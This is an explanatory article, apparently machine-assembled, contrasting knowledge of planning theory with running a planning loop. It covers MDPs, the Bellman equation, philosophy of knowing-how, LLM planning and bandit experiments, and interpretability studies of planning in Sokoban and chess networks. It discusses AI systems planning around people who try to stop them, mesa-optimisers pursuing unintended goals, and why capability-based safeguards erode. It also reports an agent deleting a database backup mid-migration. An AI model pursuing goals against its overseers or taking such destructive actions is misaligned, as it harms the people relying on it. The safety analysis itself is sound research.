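# Knowing planning theory versus running an open-ended planning loop

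## What is planning theory, and what is a planning loop?

Planning means choosing actions by first working out their likely results. Planning theory is the body of knowledge that mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists have built up about how to do this well, including decision theory, optimal control, search algorithms and the theory of Markov decision processes. A planning loop is a running computation that proposes actions, predicts their results, scores the results against a goal, picks one action, and repeats. A library can contain many books on planning theory without ever planning anything, and a chess program can plan at every move without any decision theory in its code.

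The distinction matters for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many safety researchers worry about a system that pursues a goal over a long time and plans around the people who try to stop it. To rule this out, a designer could keep planning textbooks out of the training data so that the system never learns how planning works, or leave that knowledge in and remove part of the planning loop.

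### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto, whose textbook is the standard introduction to reinforcement learning (training in which a system acts, receives a score and changes so as to score higher), present it as an exchange between an agent and its environment. The agent finds itself in some state and selects an action. The environment responds with a number, the reward, and a new state, and the exchange goes on from there. To write down an MDP one has to specify five things:

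- the states, meaning the situations that can arise;
- the actions open to the agent in each state;
- the transitions, written p(s′ | s, a): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the rewards, written R(s, a): the number that the agent receives, on average, for action a in state s;
- the discount, written γ (gamma): a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

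*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training neural networks this way, uses the same five parts in its definition. The word "Markov" adds the condition that the current state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how one describes the states. Almost anything fits the scheme, and their examples of actions range from setting the voltages on a robot arm's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

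The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99. A reward of 1 then counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach it sooner. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ at 0.95 would then expect to last about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

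The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by the discount once for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

### The Bellman equation

The method for doing so goes back to the American mathematician Richard Bellman. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, had in mind such problems as running production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic and stocking department stores, where each decision changes the situation in which one makes the next. The obvious procedure is to list every possible policy, work out the return of each and take the best. Bellman dismissed this as impractical for even a moderate number of stages and choices. In its place he put what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was,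 the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state that it produced. A planner therefore never has to compare whole futures. It has to compare first steps, provided that it has a figure for what each resulting state is worth. In modern notation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, the highest expected return that any policy can get from there. The operator maxₐ takes the largest result over all actions a. R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The sum Σ weights the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability, which gives the average value of the next state. The factor γ shrinks that average because it is one step in the future. V appears on both sides, so the equation doesn't give V directly. Each state has its own equation, so an MDP with n states gives n equations in n unknowns. Sutton and Barto note that for a finite MDP these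 equations have exactly one solution.

### Sell or build

Suppose a small firm has one half-finished product. In state S it can sell, which earns 2 and ends the process, or build, which earns 0 and always leads to state T. In T it can only sell, which earns 5 and ends the process. The discount factor is 0.9.

A planner that looks one step ahead compares the immediate rewards, 2 for selling and 0 for building, and sells. A planner that looks two steps ahead also considers T, where selling gives a reward of 5. That reward comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 2, and the planner builds. Both planners use the same rewards, transitions and equation, and they choose differently only because one looks further ahead.

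Other terms in the equation can also reverse the choice. Building is better only when 5γ is more than 2, so with a discount factor under 0.4 the two-step planner sells. If building succeeded only 40% of the time and otherwise left the firm with nothing, the discounted sum over next states would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8, and selling would again be better.

### The equation in print and the equation at work

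The Bellman equation in a textbook has no value for S in it. Somebody or something has to do the arithmetic. The simplest way is value iteration, which Sutton and Barto describe as "turning the Bellman optimality equation into an update rule". Start with a guess for every state, say zero. Put the guesses into the right-hand side, work it out, and take the results as the new guesses. One pass through all the states is a sweep. For the firm the sweeps go like this:

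| | Value of S | Value of T | Best action in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 | none yet |
| Sweep 1 | 2 | 5 | sell |
| Sweep 2 | 4.5 | 5 | build |
| Sweep 3 | 4.5 | 5 | build |

The third sweep changes nothing, so the procedure stops. On larger problems it stops when the largest change in a sweep falls below a small threshold. Murphy explains that this works because the worst error after each sweep is at most γ times what it was before.

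Bellman's paper contains both forms, a few lines apart. In one, a function f equals the result of applying a certain operation to f. This is a condition that a given function either meets or fails to meet. The other adds subscripts to the same symbols, so that applying the operation to guess number n yields guess number n + 1. This is a procedure, and running it requires the transitions and rewards of a particular problem, a first guess, and a machine.

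Someone who knows the theory and the problem perfectly may still be unable to compute a solution. In backgammon, the rules and the dice odds are known exactly, but the game has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. They compare this to a Rubik's cube, which a person may understand completely and still fail to solve. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) separates the planning problem, in which the agent knows the MDP and only has to find a good policy, from the learning problem, in which it must also estimate the MDP from experience.

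The results of that work can be used after it is finished. One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a single delicate machine, which at each use either extracts a fixed share of the gold in a mine or breaks for good. Bellman solved the equation on paper and got a simple rule, which is to send the machine to the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. A foreman who follows this rule makes the best possible choices without thinking past the next use. Bellman warned that the rule fails in more complicated versions of the problem, and stored answers often have this weakness. A neural network can do what the foreman does on a vast scale if the search happens during training and the network then produces answers directly, which is called amortised computation. Some trained networks may also run internal searches that nobody wrote, so the absence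 of a search program does not prove that there is no planning loop.

### The parts of a loop

Value iteration solves the firm's problem in three sweeps, but a system that acts in a changing world has to keep planning. Murphy describes the usual arrangement, which engineers call model predictive control. The system uses a model to search over possible futures from the present state, scores them, takes the first action of the best one, observes what happens, and searches again. This requires a world model, a goal or score, a search procedure, a horizon, an action channel and observation.

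The world model is the part of the system that predicts what follows from a situation or an action. In the firm's case it includes the fact that building leads to T, and a planner without that fact would have no reason to build. A model need not list every outcome with its probability. Sutton and Barto use the example of a dozen dice. A program that simulates rolling them and reports the total is easy to write. Working out the probability of every total is harder, and many kinds of search need only the simulated rolls.

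A planner needs a goal, or score, to rank actions, however good its predictions are. Murphy points out that engineers can train a world model on data without rewards and later use it to optimise any reward function. Different planners could use the same model of a city's traffic to save fuel, save time or cause a jam.

The search procedure determines which futures the system examines. Examining all of them soon becomes impractical, because the computation for a full forward search grows as the number of states times the number of actions, raised to the power of the depth. With three states and two actions, that is already about 60 million at depth ten. Practical methods therefore examine only some futures. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used in 2016 to beat an 18-time world champion, simulates many futures, spends more of the simulations on opening moves that have scored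 well so far, and continues until its time runs out.

The horizon is how far into the future outcomes count, which is different from the depth of the search. Suppose the firm's planner searches only one step deep but has in memory, from an earlier computation, that T is worth 5. It scores building at 4.5 and builds, as the two-step planner did. Sutton and Barto show that this holds generally, since a one-step search that uses the optimal values picks the actions that are best in the long run. A planner with a very short search can therefore still have a long horizon, so limiting how many steps a system looks ahead may not make it safer.

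An action channel, such as a motor, a payment system or a network connection, carries out the chosen action. Without one, the loop only produces a recommendation that somebody else has to act on. Observation gives the system information about what happened, though usually not all of it. A robot in a maze may see only the corridor in front of it, and many corridors look alike, so the system keeps an estimate of its situation and corrects it with each new observation. A planner with no observations could still act, but only by following a fixed sequence of actions. The system can also use observations to improve its world model or its policy, so that it gets better at its task as the loop runs. The action channel and observation together make up environment access, which for a present-day AI system includes tools, code execution and the internet.

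### Narrow loops and open-ended ones

A loop can have most of these parts and be quite harmless. A route planner is an everyday example. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes one whose states are road segments and whose actions are the permitted moves from one segment to the next. Each segment has a reward, which is the negative of its cost, and the destination is a state with zero reward that no action leaves. The rewards are inferred from the routes that travellers prefer, computed once for every segment and stored. When a request comes in, a fast graph search finds the path with the highest total reward. The path may cross a whole country, so the horizon is long. But the world model contains only roads, the user supplies the goal, the search ends when it finds a route, and a person does the driving.

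A planning loop can even run forever and stay narrow. Textbooks distinguish episodic tasks, which end, from continuing tasks, which go on without limit. In one of Sutton and Barto's continuing tasks, Jack manages two car-rental sites and decides each night how many cars to move between them. Each rental earns $10 and each car moved costs $2. Neither site holds more than 20 cars and Jack can move at most five a night, so however long a planner runs, the problem has only 441 states and 11 actions, each a number of cars to move.

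An open-ended loop has no fixed task, stopping point or time limit that bounds what it may pursue. Murphy recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard thought experiment, in which a user rewards an agent for making as many paper clips as possible. An optimal agent may turn the whole world into a paper-clip factory, because the user forgot to specify the constraints and "as many as possible" sets no limit. Jack's planner also maximises and never stops, but it is harmless because it has a short list of actions and its model covers only two parking lots. The paper-clip maker has a model of everything and may use any means that works.

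An AI agent that can write and run code and browse the internet can take most of the actions open to a person at a keyboard, and nobody has listed those actions in advance. Any limit on such a system has to come from its task, its time, its access, or its training. A cautious designer might keep planning theory out of the system's training data, cut off feedback from the consequences of its actions, shorten its planning horizon, or close off its access to an environment. Each of these makes the system less useful, and they do not all prevent the same thing, so the designer has to decide which to use.

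## Can a system know planning theory without planning?

A person or program that can state planning theory, explain it and pass an exam in it is a harder case than a library of planning books, which cannot answer questions about planning. Philosophers argued about what such knowledge amounts to long before there were programs to test.

### Rules that nobody applies

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a particular triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has him write this down as another premise, C, and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds D,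 which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still writing, with about a thousand premises in his notebook. The Tortoise has accepted everything needed to infer Z but never infers it, and adding another premise cannot change that.

The firm from the previous section, which could sell for 2 or build for a discounted 4.5, can get stuck in the same way. A file could contain its rewards, its transitions and the Bellman equation, along with a sentence stating that a planner should take the action with the highest value and another stating that one should follow that sentence. Even with both sentences in the file, the firm would not have sold or built anything.

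Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, used Carroll's puzzle in the 1940s to separate knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all, recites them on demand, and goes on playing stupidly. Ryle was arguing against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a true proposition and then acting on it. Consulting can also be done well or badly, since a player has to pick the maxim that fits the position on the board. If that choice also required consulting a maxim, the player would need a second maxim for picking the first, a third for picking the second, and so on. Ryle concluded that skill does not consist of stored propositions. He added that people reasoned soundly before Aristotle wrote down any rules for it.

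Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposing view, called intellectualism, in "Knowing How" (2001). They argued from grammar that to know where to buy a newspaper is to know, of some place, that one can buy a newspaper there. Likewise, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. The person must also grasp that way practically, as a rider does, and not only by pointing at someone else on a bicycle. They answered the regress by denying that using knowledge requires a separate act of consulting it. Someone who turns a door handle is using the knowledge that handles open doors, usually without thinking about it. Stanley and Williamson also distinguished knowing how to do something from being able to do it, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

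On both accounts, a system can state planning theory and still fail to plan. For Ryle, it would lack a skill. For Stanley and Williamson, it would hold the facts in a form that doesn't guide action. But if knowledge can guide action without a separate step of consulting it, as the intellectualist reply holds, an engineer may find no separate part to remove. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether a given system uses its knowledge of planning to plan.

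### The algorithm in the prompt

Language models, the neural networks trained on large amounts of text that underlie present AI assistants, made such experiments possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes out a correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to execute it. The model may be unable to run the procedure, as a person who understands long division may lose track at the twentieth digit. Or it may be able to run the procedure, but nothing triggers it to start.

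The best-known experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The method is short. The player moves all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

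*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on this puzzle and three others. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five disks, but the models' accuracy fell towards zero from about seven or eight. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at roughly the same size. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of counters, which models are less likely to have memorised.

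Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had mostly measured how much text the models would write. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens covers 12 or 13 disks at most. Models stopped well short of that, sometimes with a note that they were keeping the answer from getting too long. Some instances of River Crossing, another of the puzzles, had no solution, and the graders marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded nearly every time, though he ran few trials.

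In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest Hanoi puzzles and the impossible crossings but kept their conclusion. Their best argument was that the first mistake on eight disks came at around move 40 of 255, well before any length limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of it in dialogue did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. But on the solvable crossings, the same model handled as many as 100 pairs of travellers.

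Most of this fits a model that understands the method and makes occasional slips. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish 255 moves without an error in about 8% of attempts. At 99.9% per move, the figure is 77%. A small gain in reliability can therefore take the model from usually failing to usually succeeding, with no change in its ability to explain the puzzle.

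*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a simpler test. The researchers gave 15 models two numbers and a numbered list of arithmetic steps, such as adding the first result to the second and then dividing by the third. The models only had to follow the list. Average accuracy was 63% with five steps and 20% with 95. Accuracy fell by about another 24 percentage points when steps could refer to results from up to seven steps back. Models often skipped steps or answered before reaching the end. Length limits explain little of this, because the researchers reran any attempt that hit the limit with the longest context the model supported. The test was strict, since one mistake usually makes the final number wrong, and it included only models with downloadable weights, working without tools.

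*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes such failures to the design of the networks, which work by a kind of association and have no registers for storing exact values. The survey's remedy is to have an external interpreter, a program that runs code, execute the algorithm. Lawsen's 15-disk test divided the work the same way. So the models' failures in the puzzle experiments came mostly from an inability to execute the algorithm, which an ordinary computer can do for them.

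### The right calculation and the wrong choice

Pressing one of five buttons takes no such stamina, yet models have failed at this too. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, each button pays out at its own unknown average rate, and the player wants the highest total. The player must explore, trying buttons to learn their rates, and also exploit what it has learned. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the button with the highest:

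score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of that button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has seldom tried. Suppose that after ten presses, button A has averaged 0.6 over eight tries and button B 0.5 over two. A scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36 and B scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so UCB presses B. A greedy player, who looks only at the averages, would press A and, if B is better, might never learn it.

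Early models were mostly greedy. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a game with five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button and never went back to it in more than 60% of the 500-round runs. Across three models and dozens of combinations of prompt and settings, only one combination led to proper exploration. That combination used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a table of each button's average, calculated by ordinary code.

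These experiments did not establish that a model had UCB available when it chose badly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They told Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the scores from the history of play, and act on them. The model's calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and roughly 60% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The model had done the arithmetic and been told to use it, which puts it close to the Tortoise's position. Inability is a poor explanation, because copying a button's name is far easier than computing its score.

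Two further results support that. When the researchers made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start, it nearly matched UCB, so it could choose sensibly once it had the information and mainly failed to look for it. Reinforcement learning on the rewards from such games also made the 2-billion-parameter model explore more and lose less. In noughts and crosses, the same kind of training raised its average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win every time. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing. The researchers did not repeat the test of calculation against choice on the trained models, so the results show better play but are only indirect evidence of a closer link between calculation and choice.

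By August 2026 some models explored well, within limits. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 (always the best) to 1 (always the worst). With three options named by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B both scored about 0.15, level with a UCB algorithm. When the options had meaningful names instead, including a version in which the worst option was labeled "Highest", regret rose to as much as 0.56 for Gemini and 0.90 for Qwen. The rewards in this comparison had no random noise, so the game was easier than GPT-4's. Even so, names unrelated to the rewards could stop the models from following a procedure they otherwise followed.

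Models have also been weak at the separate skill of using the evidence they have already gathered. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found reasoning models the most promising at this, but every model they studied did worse than a simple linear regression.

### Abilities left unused

All these experiments measure performance, which mixes what a system can do with how far it does it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they compute it as

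goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A value of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model can do a task badly and still score 1 if it lacks the ability to do better.

The "full use" figure is hard to find. In one task a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by around 10%, so a careful builder would measure several times and average. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers using the choices of a builder that made errors of that size. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm and the model's own towers 16.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be (16.5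 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most models fell clearly short on at least some tasks. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was only one stage of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower from the single readings. The researchers told only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to "really go for it", which improved its results but left them well below what its measured abilities allowed.

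This comes closer than any puzzle to showing an ability that is not fully used. It assumes that a model that can do each part alone can also do the parts together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a related warning that, in behavioural tests generally, constant failure may come from limited ability and not be evidence of whether a system pursues the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short, that compete with accurate measurement. They also had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

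### How far the gap has closed

The gap between knowing planning theory and being able to plan has closed almost entirely on classical planning problems. These problems give the solver a starting situation, a list of permitted actions and a goal, and ask for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) built 360 new problems modelled on the latest International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning software, and checked each answer with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-5 was about level with the conventional planners. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a meaningless one, so that models couldn't rely on what they had read about trucks or blocks, scores fell, but Gemini remained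 competitive. A few years earlier, influential studies had found that language models could not reliably solve even simple problems of this kind.

Writing one plan for a fully described problem is still easier than staying on course through a long task where things go wrong. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models, working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They gradually lengthened the tasks and sorted the failures by cause. As the tasks got longer, planning errors and memory lapses became the main causes. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished.

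Some of that weakness comes from how agents choose the next step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which takes whatever looks best now, like the one-step planner that sold the half-finished product. In their main test, Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, answered questions by following links through a database of facts, and the researchers changed only how it chose the next link. Choosing by immediate appeal led it into traps at the first step, and it rarely recovered. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced a trap. The researchers then wrote a scaffold, code around the model that simulates several futures, uses the results to choose the next step, takes that step and plans again. With it, the small model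 often beat GPT-4o reasoning step by step. They conclude that planning cannot be reduced to reasoning, but their proofs cover only policies that score each step on its own. A model that writes out several plans and compares their outcomes before it acts is not such a policy, and the competition results suggest that the strongest models now do something of the kind.

The scaffold added no planning theory to the small model. It supplied the loop from outside, which makes it hard to say whether an agent's planning ability is in the model or the scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks inside a better scaffold, and lists how to divide the credit between them as an open problem. It also reports that the length of task models can complete has been growing roughly exponentially.

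### Which gap could safety rest on?

If a system that has learned every planning textbook fails to plan because it cannot carry out the procedures, its designer cannot rely on that failure as a safeguard for long. More reliable execution of each step, a code interpreter, a scaffold or a larger model would each fix part of the problem, and developers are working on all of them for ordinary commercial reasons. A designer who relied on language models' poor planning scores a few years ago would by now have lost the safeguard, even without changing the system's purpose.

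The other kind of gap could last. A system might be able to run the planning procedure but never start it unprompted, because it has no standing goal and was never rewarded in training for bringing anything about. Greater ability would make it better at explaining plans and producing them on request, but wouldn't give it anything to pursue. One can tell which kind of gap a system has by making the task easier. If an interpreter or a shorter task restores performance, the problem was ability. If the system does each part well alone but still doesn't use those parts in the full task, something else is missing.

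No experiment so far has cleanly shown a lasting gap between knowing planning theory and planning. In each one a person set the goal, and the models generally began work on it. Schmied and Everitt and their colleagues found a loose connection between what a model has worked out and what it then does, and rewarding results seems to strengthen it. A prompt, or a few lines of code that call the model repeatedly, can start a model that doesn't start on its own. A network that searches internally may also be planning even when it fails to act on a method it has stated. A developer who wanted the gap to last would therefore have to control the system's training and the code around it, regardless of how much planning theory the system knew.

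## Can a network plan without being taught the theory, and how can one tell?

A neural network can also learn to plan when its training data contain no planning theory. The best-studied example saw no text and learned a box-pushing puzzle from its attempts and a score for each one. Researchers who wanted to show that it plans had to rule out the simpler explanation that training had stored good moves for the kinds of situation it encountered, because planning and stored moves can produce similar behavior.

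### Stored answers and live search

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses both a search and a neural network. It trains on games it plays against itself, in which a Monte Carlo tree search picks each move. Training adjusts the neural network, called the policy network, so that the probability it gives each move matches the share of simulations, or visits, that the search used on that move, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). If the search used 800 of its 1,000 visits on a knight move, the network should give that move a probability of 80%.

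Afterwards the policy network can play without the search program. The position goes through its layers once, in a forward pass, and a move comes out. This is amortised computation, like the foreman's rule for the gold mines. Playing this way, the network earned ratings between 2,099 and 2,306 on the chess site Lichess, depending on the time limit, a level few human players reach. A live search takes computing time at every move, but it can find a good move in a position unlike any in training.

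Even with the search program switched off, the network may run a search of its own that it learned in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, analysed this possibility, called learned optimisation. Training looks for a network that scores well, and a network can score well by searching over possible actions. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser. They worried that it could search for something slightly different from what its trainers scored and still do well in training, because training rewards good results and doesn't set the network's internal goal directly. In 2019 mesa-optimisers were a hypothesis. No example existed, according to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, who describe one in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

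### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

The example network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse, seen from above. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck there and the puzzle becomes unsolvable. A player who always picks the move that looks best at the moment is likely to lose.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all of these numbers three times before each move, and researchers call each update a tick. Its training was model-free, meaning that the designers supplied rewards but no world model or search procedure. It still outplayed MuZero, which searches explicitly with a model it has learned. Taufeeque and colleagues report that extra time also helps the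 network, raising its solve rate by 4.7% when it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. A planner would benefit in this way, but a large collection of rules of thumb might too.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to influence its actions. The agent doesn't need a separate world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

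They began by looking for plans in the network's memory. For each square they asked two things about the rest of the game: from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The answer to either is up, down, left, right or never. To read the answers out of the network they trained probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers. It multiplies them by the square's 32 numbers, adds up the results, and predicts the answer with the highest total:

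score of answer k = wₖ · g

Here g stands for the square's 32 numbers and wₖ for the weights of answer k. A probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban, so any success must come from information already in the network. Similar probes trained on the bare board did much worse. When the researchers drew the original probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

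They then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. In one level the network first drew a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. To test this beyond individual examples, the researchers made the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted the later moves more accurately as the ticks went by, so the plan was improving while the board stayed the same. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker and consists mainly of levels in which it replaced a bad route with a better one.

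The last step was to change a plan and see whether behaviour followed. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short route. They then added a probe's weights to the network's own memory:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction leading into the long route at its start. In 200 levels where the player had two routes, the network then solved the level the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, where the choice was between routes for a box, the change worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Adding random numbers of the same overall size worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the player's route and 4% to 32% for the box's. In the examples the researchers drew, the arrows for the rest of the board changed to fit the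 new route, which suggests that the network had formed a different plan and hadn't merely been nudged at each step.

### How the Sokoban network searches

Bush and colleagues read the plan through probes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read it directly. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a channel, a map of the board with one value per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan, which they call path channels. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right.

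Suppose a box stands a few squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The network first switches on the "right" channel at the box's square and at the square just before the target. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, then copy the value one square further each time they are applied. Some extend the route forwards from the box and others extend it backwards from the target, until the two pieces meet. Other kernels add a turn, and because these are weaker, routes bend mainly when they can't go straight on. Walls put negative values into the channels, and the same kernels carry these values back along a route that leads to a wall, erasing it from its far end and leaving room for another. If two routes for a box remain, each weakens the other at the square where they part until only the slightly stronger one is left.

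This is recognisably a planning loop. The network generates possible routes, and its kernels act as a small world model by encoding how a push changes a box's position. Blocked routes get low scores, one route is selected, and the process repeats at the next tick. The network depends on its path channels. When the researchers wiped the memory of those 59 channels at each step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To allow for the difference in numbers, they also wiped a random 37 of the 59, and the rate fell by 41.3%. Understanding the mechanism also let them extend it. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but strengthening the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 by 40 level.

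Hubinger's worry about goals also has a small counterpart here. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, which should have led the network to prefer short routes. But the path channels don't encode route length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it connects box and target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in a warehouse puzzle, but nobody intended it, and the rewards alone would not have revealed it.

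The loop is also narrow. Its model covers one board, its goal is to get boxes onto targets, and it ends with the level. The architecture helped too, since its memory has the same layout as the warehouse and it repeats its computation before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a differently built network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

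### A chess network that looks ahead and then ignores it

Leela's policy network is a harder case because it has no ticks. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It processes the board's 64 squares the way a language model processes words. It learned to imitate the results of a search, so it might have only stored judgements.

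In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the chess network also looks ahead. They used puzzles with a single winning line, in which the player moves first, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. Their main method, activation patching, began with a second version of each position, in which they shifted, added or removed a piece so that the winning move no longer won. They ran the network on both versions, then copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. A collapse in the network's preference for the winning move showed that the numbers for that square mattered. The square where the third move would land mattered far more than most, even before the first move had been played. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square.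 Cutting that link also weakened the network's preference for the winning move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the player's later moves. The fifth move influenced the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. Traces of the seventh were faint but still clearer than in an untrained network, which puts the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. But the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. For example, an attention head that was vital when the opponent recaptures on the square of the first move played a weaker role in other puzzles. The mechanism is therefore less uniform than a search program, which treats every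 position the same way.

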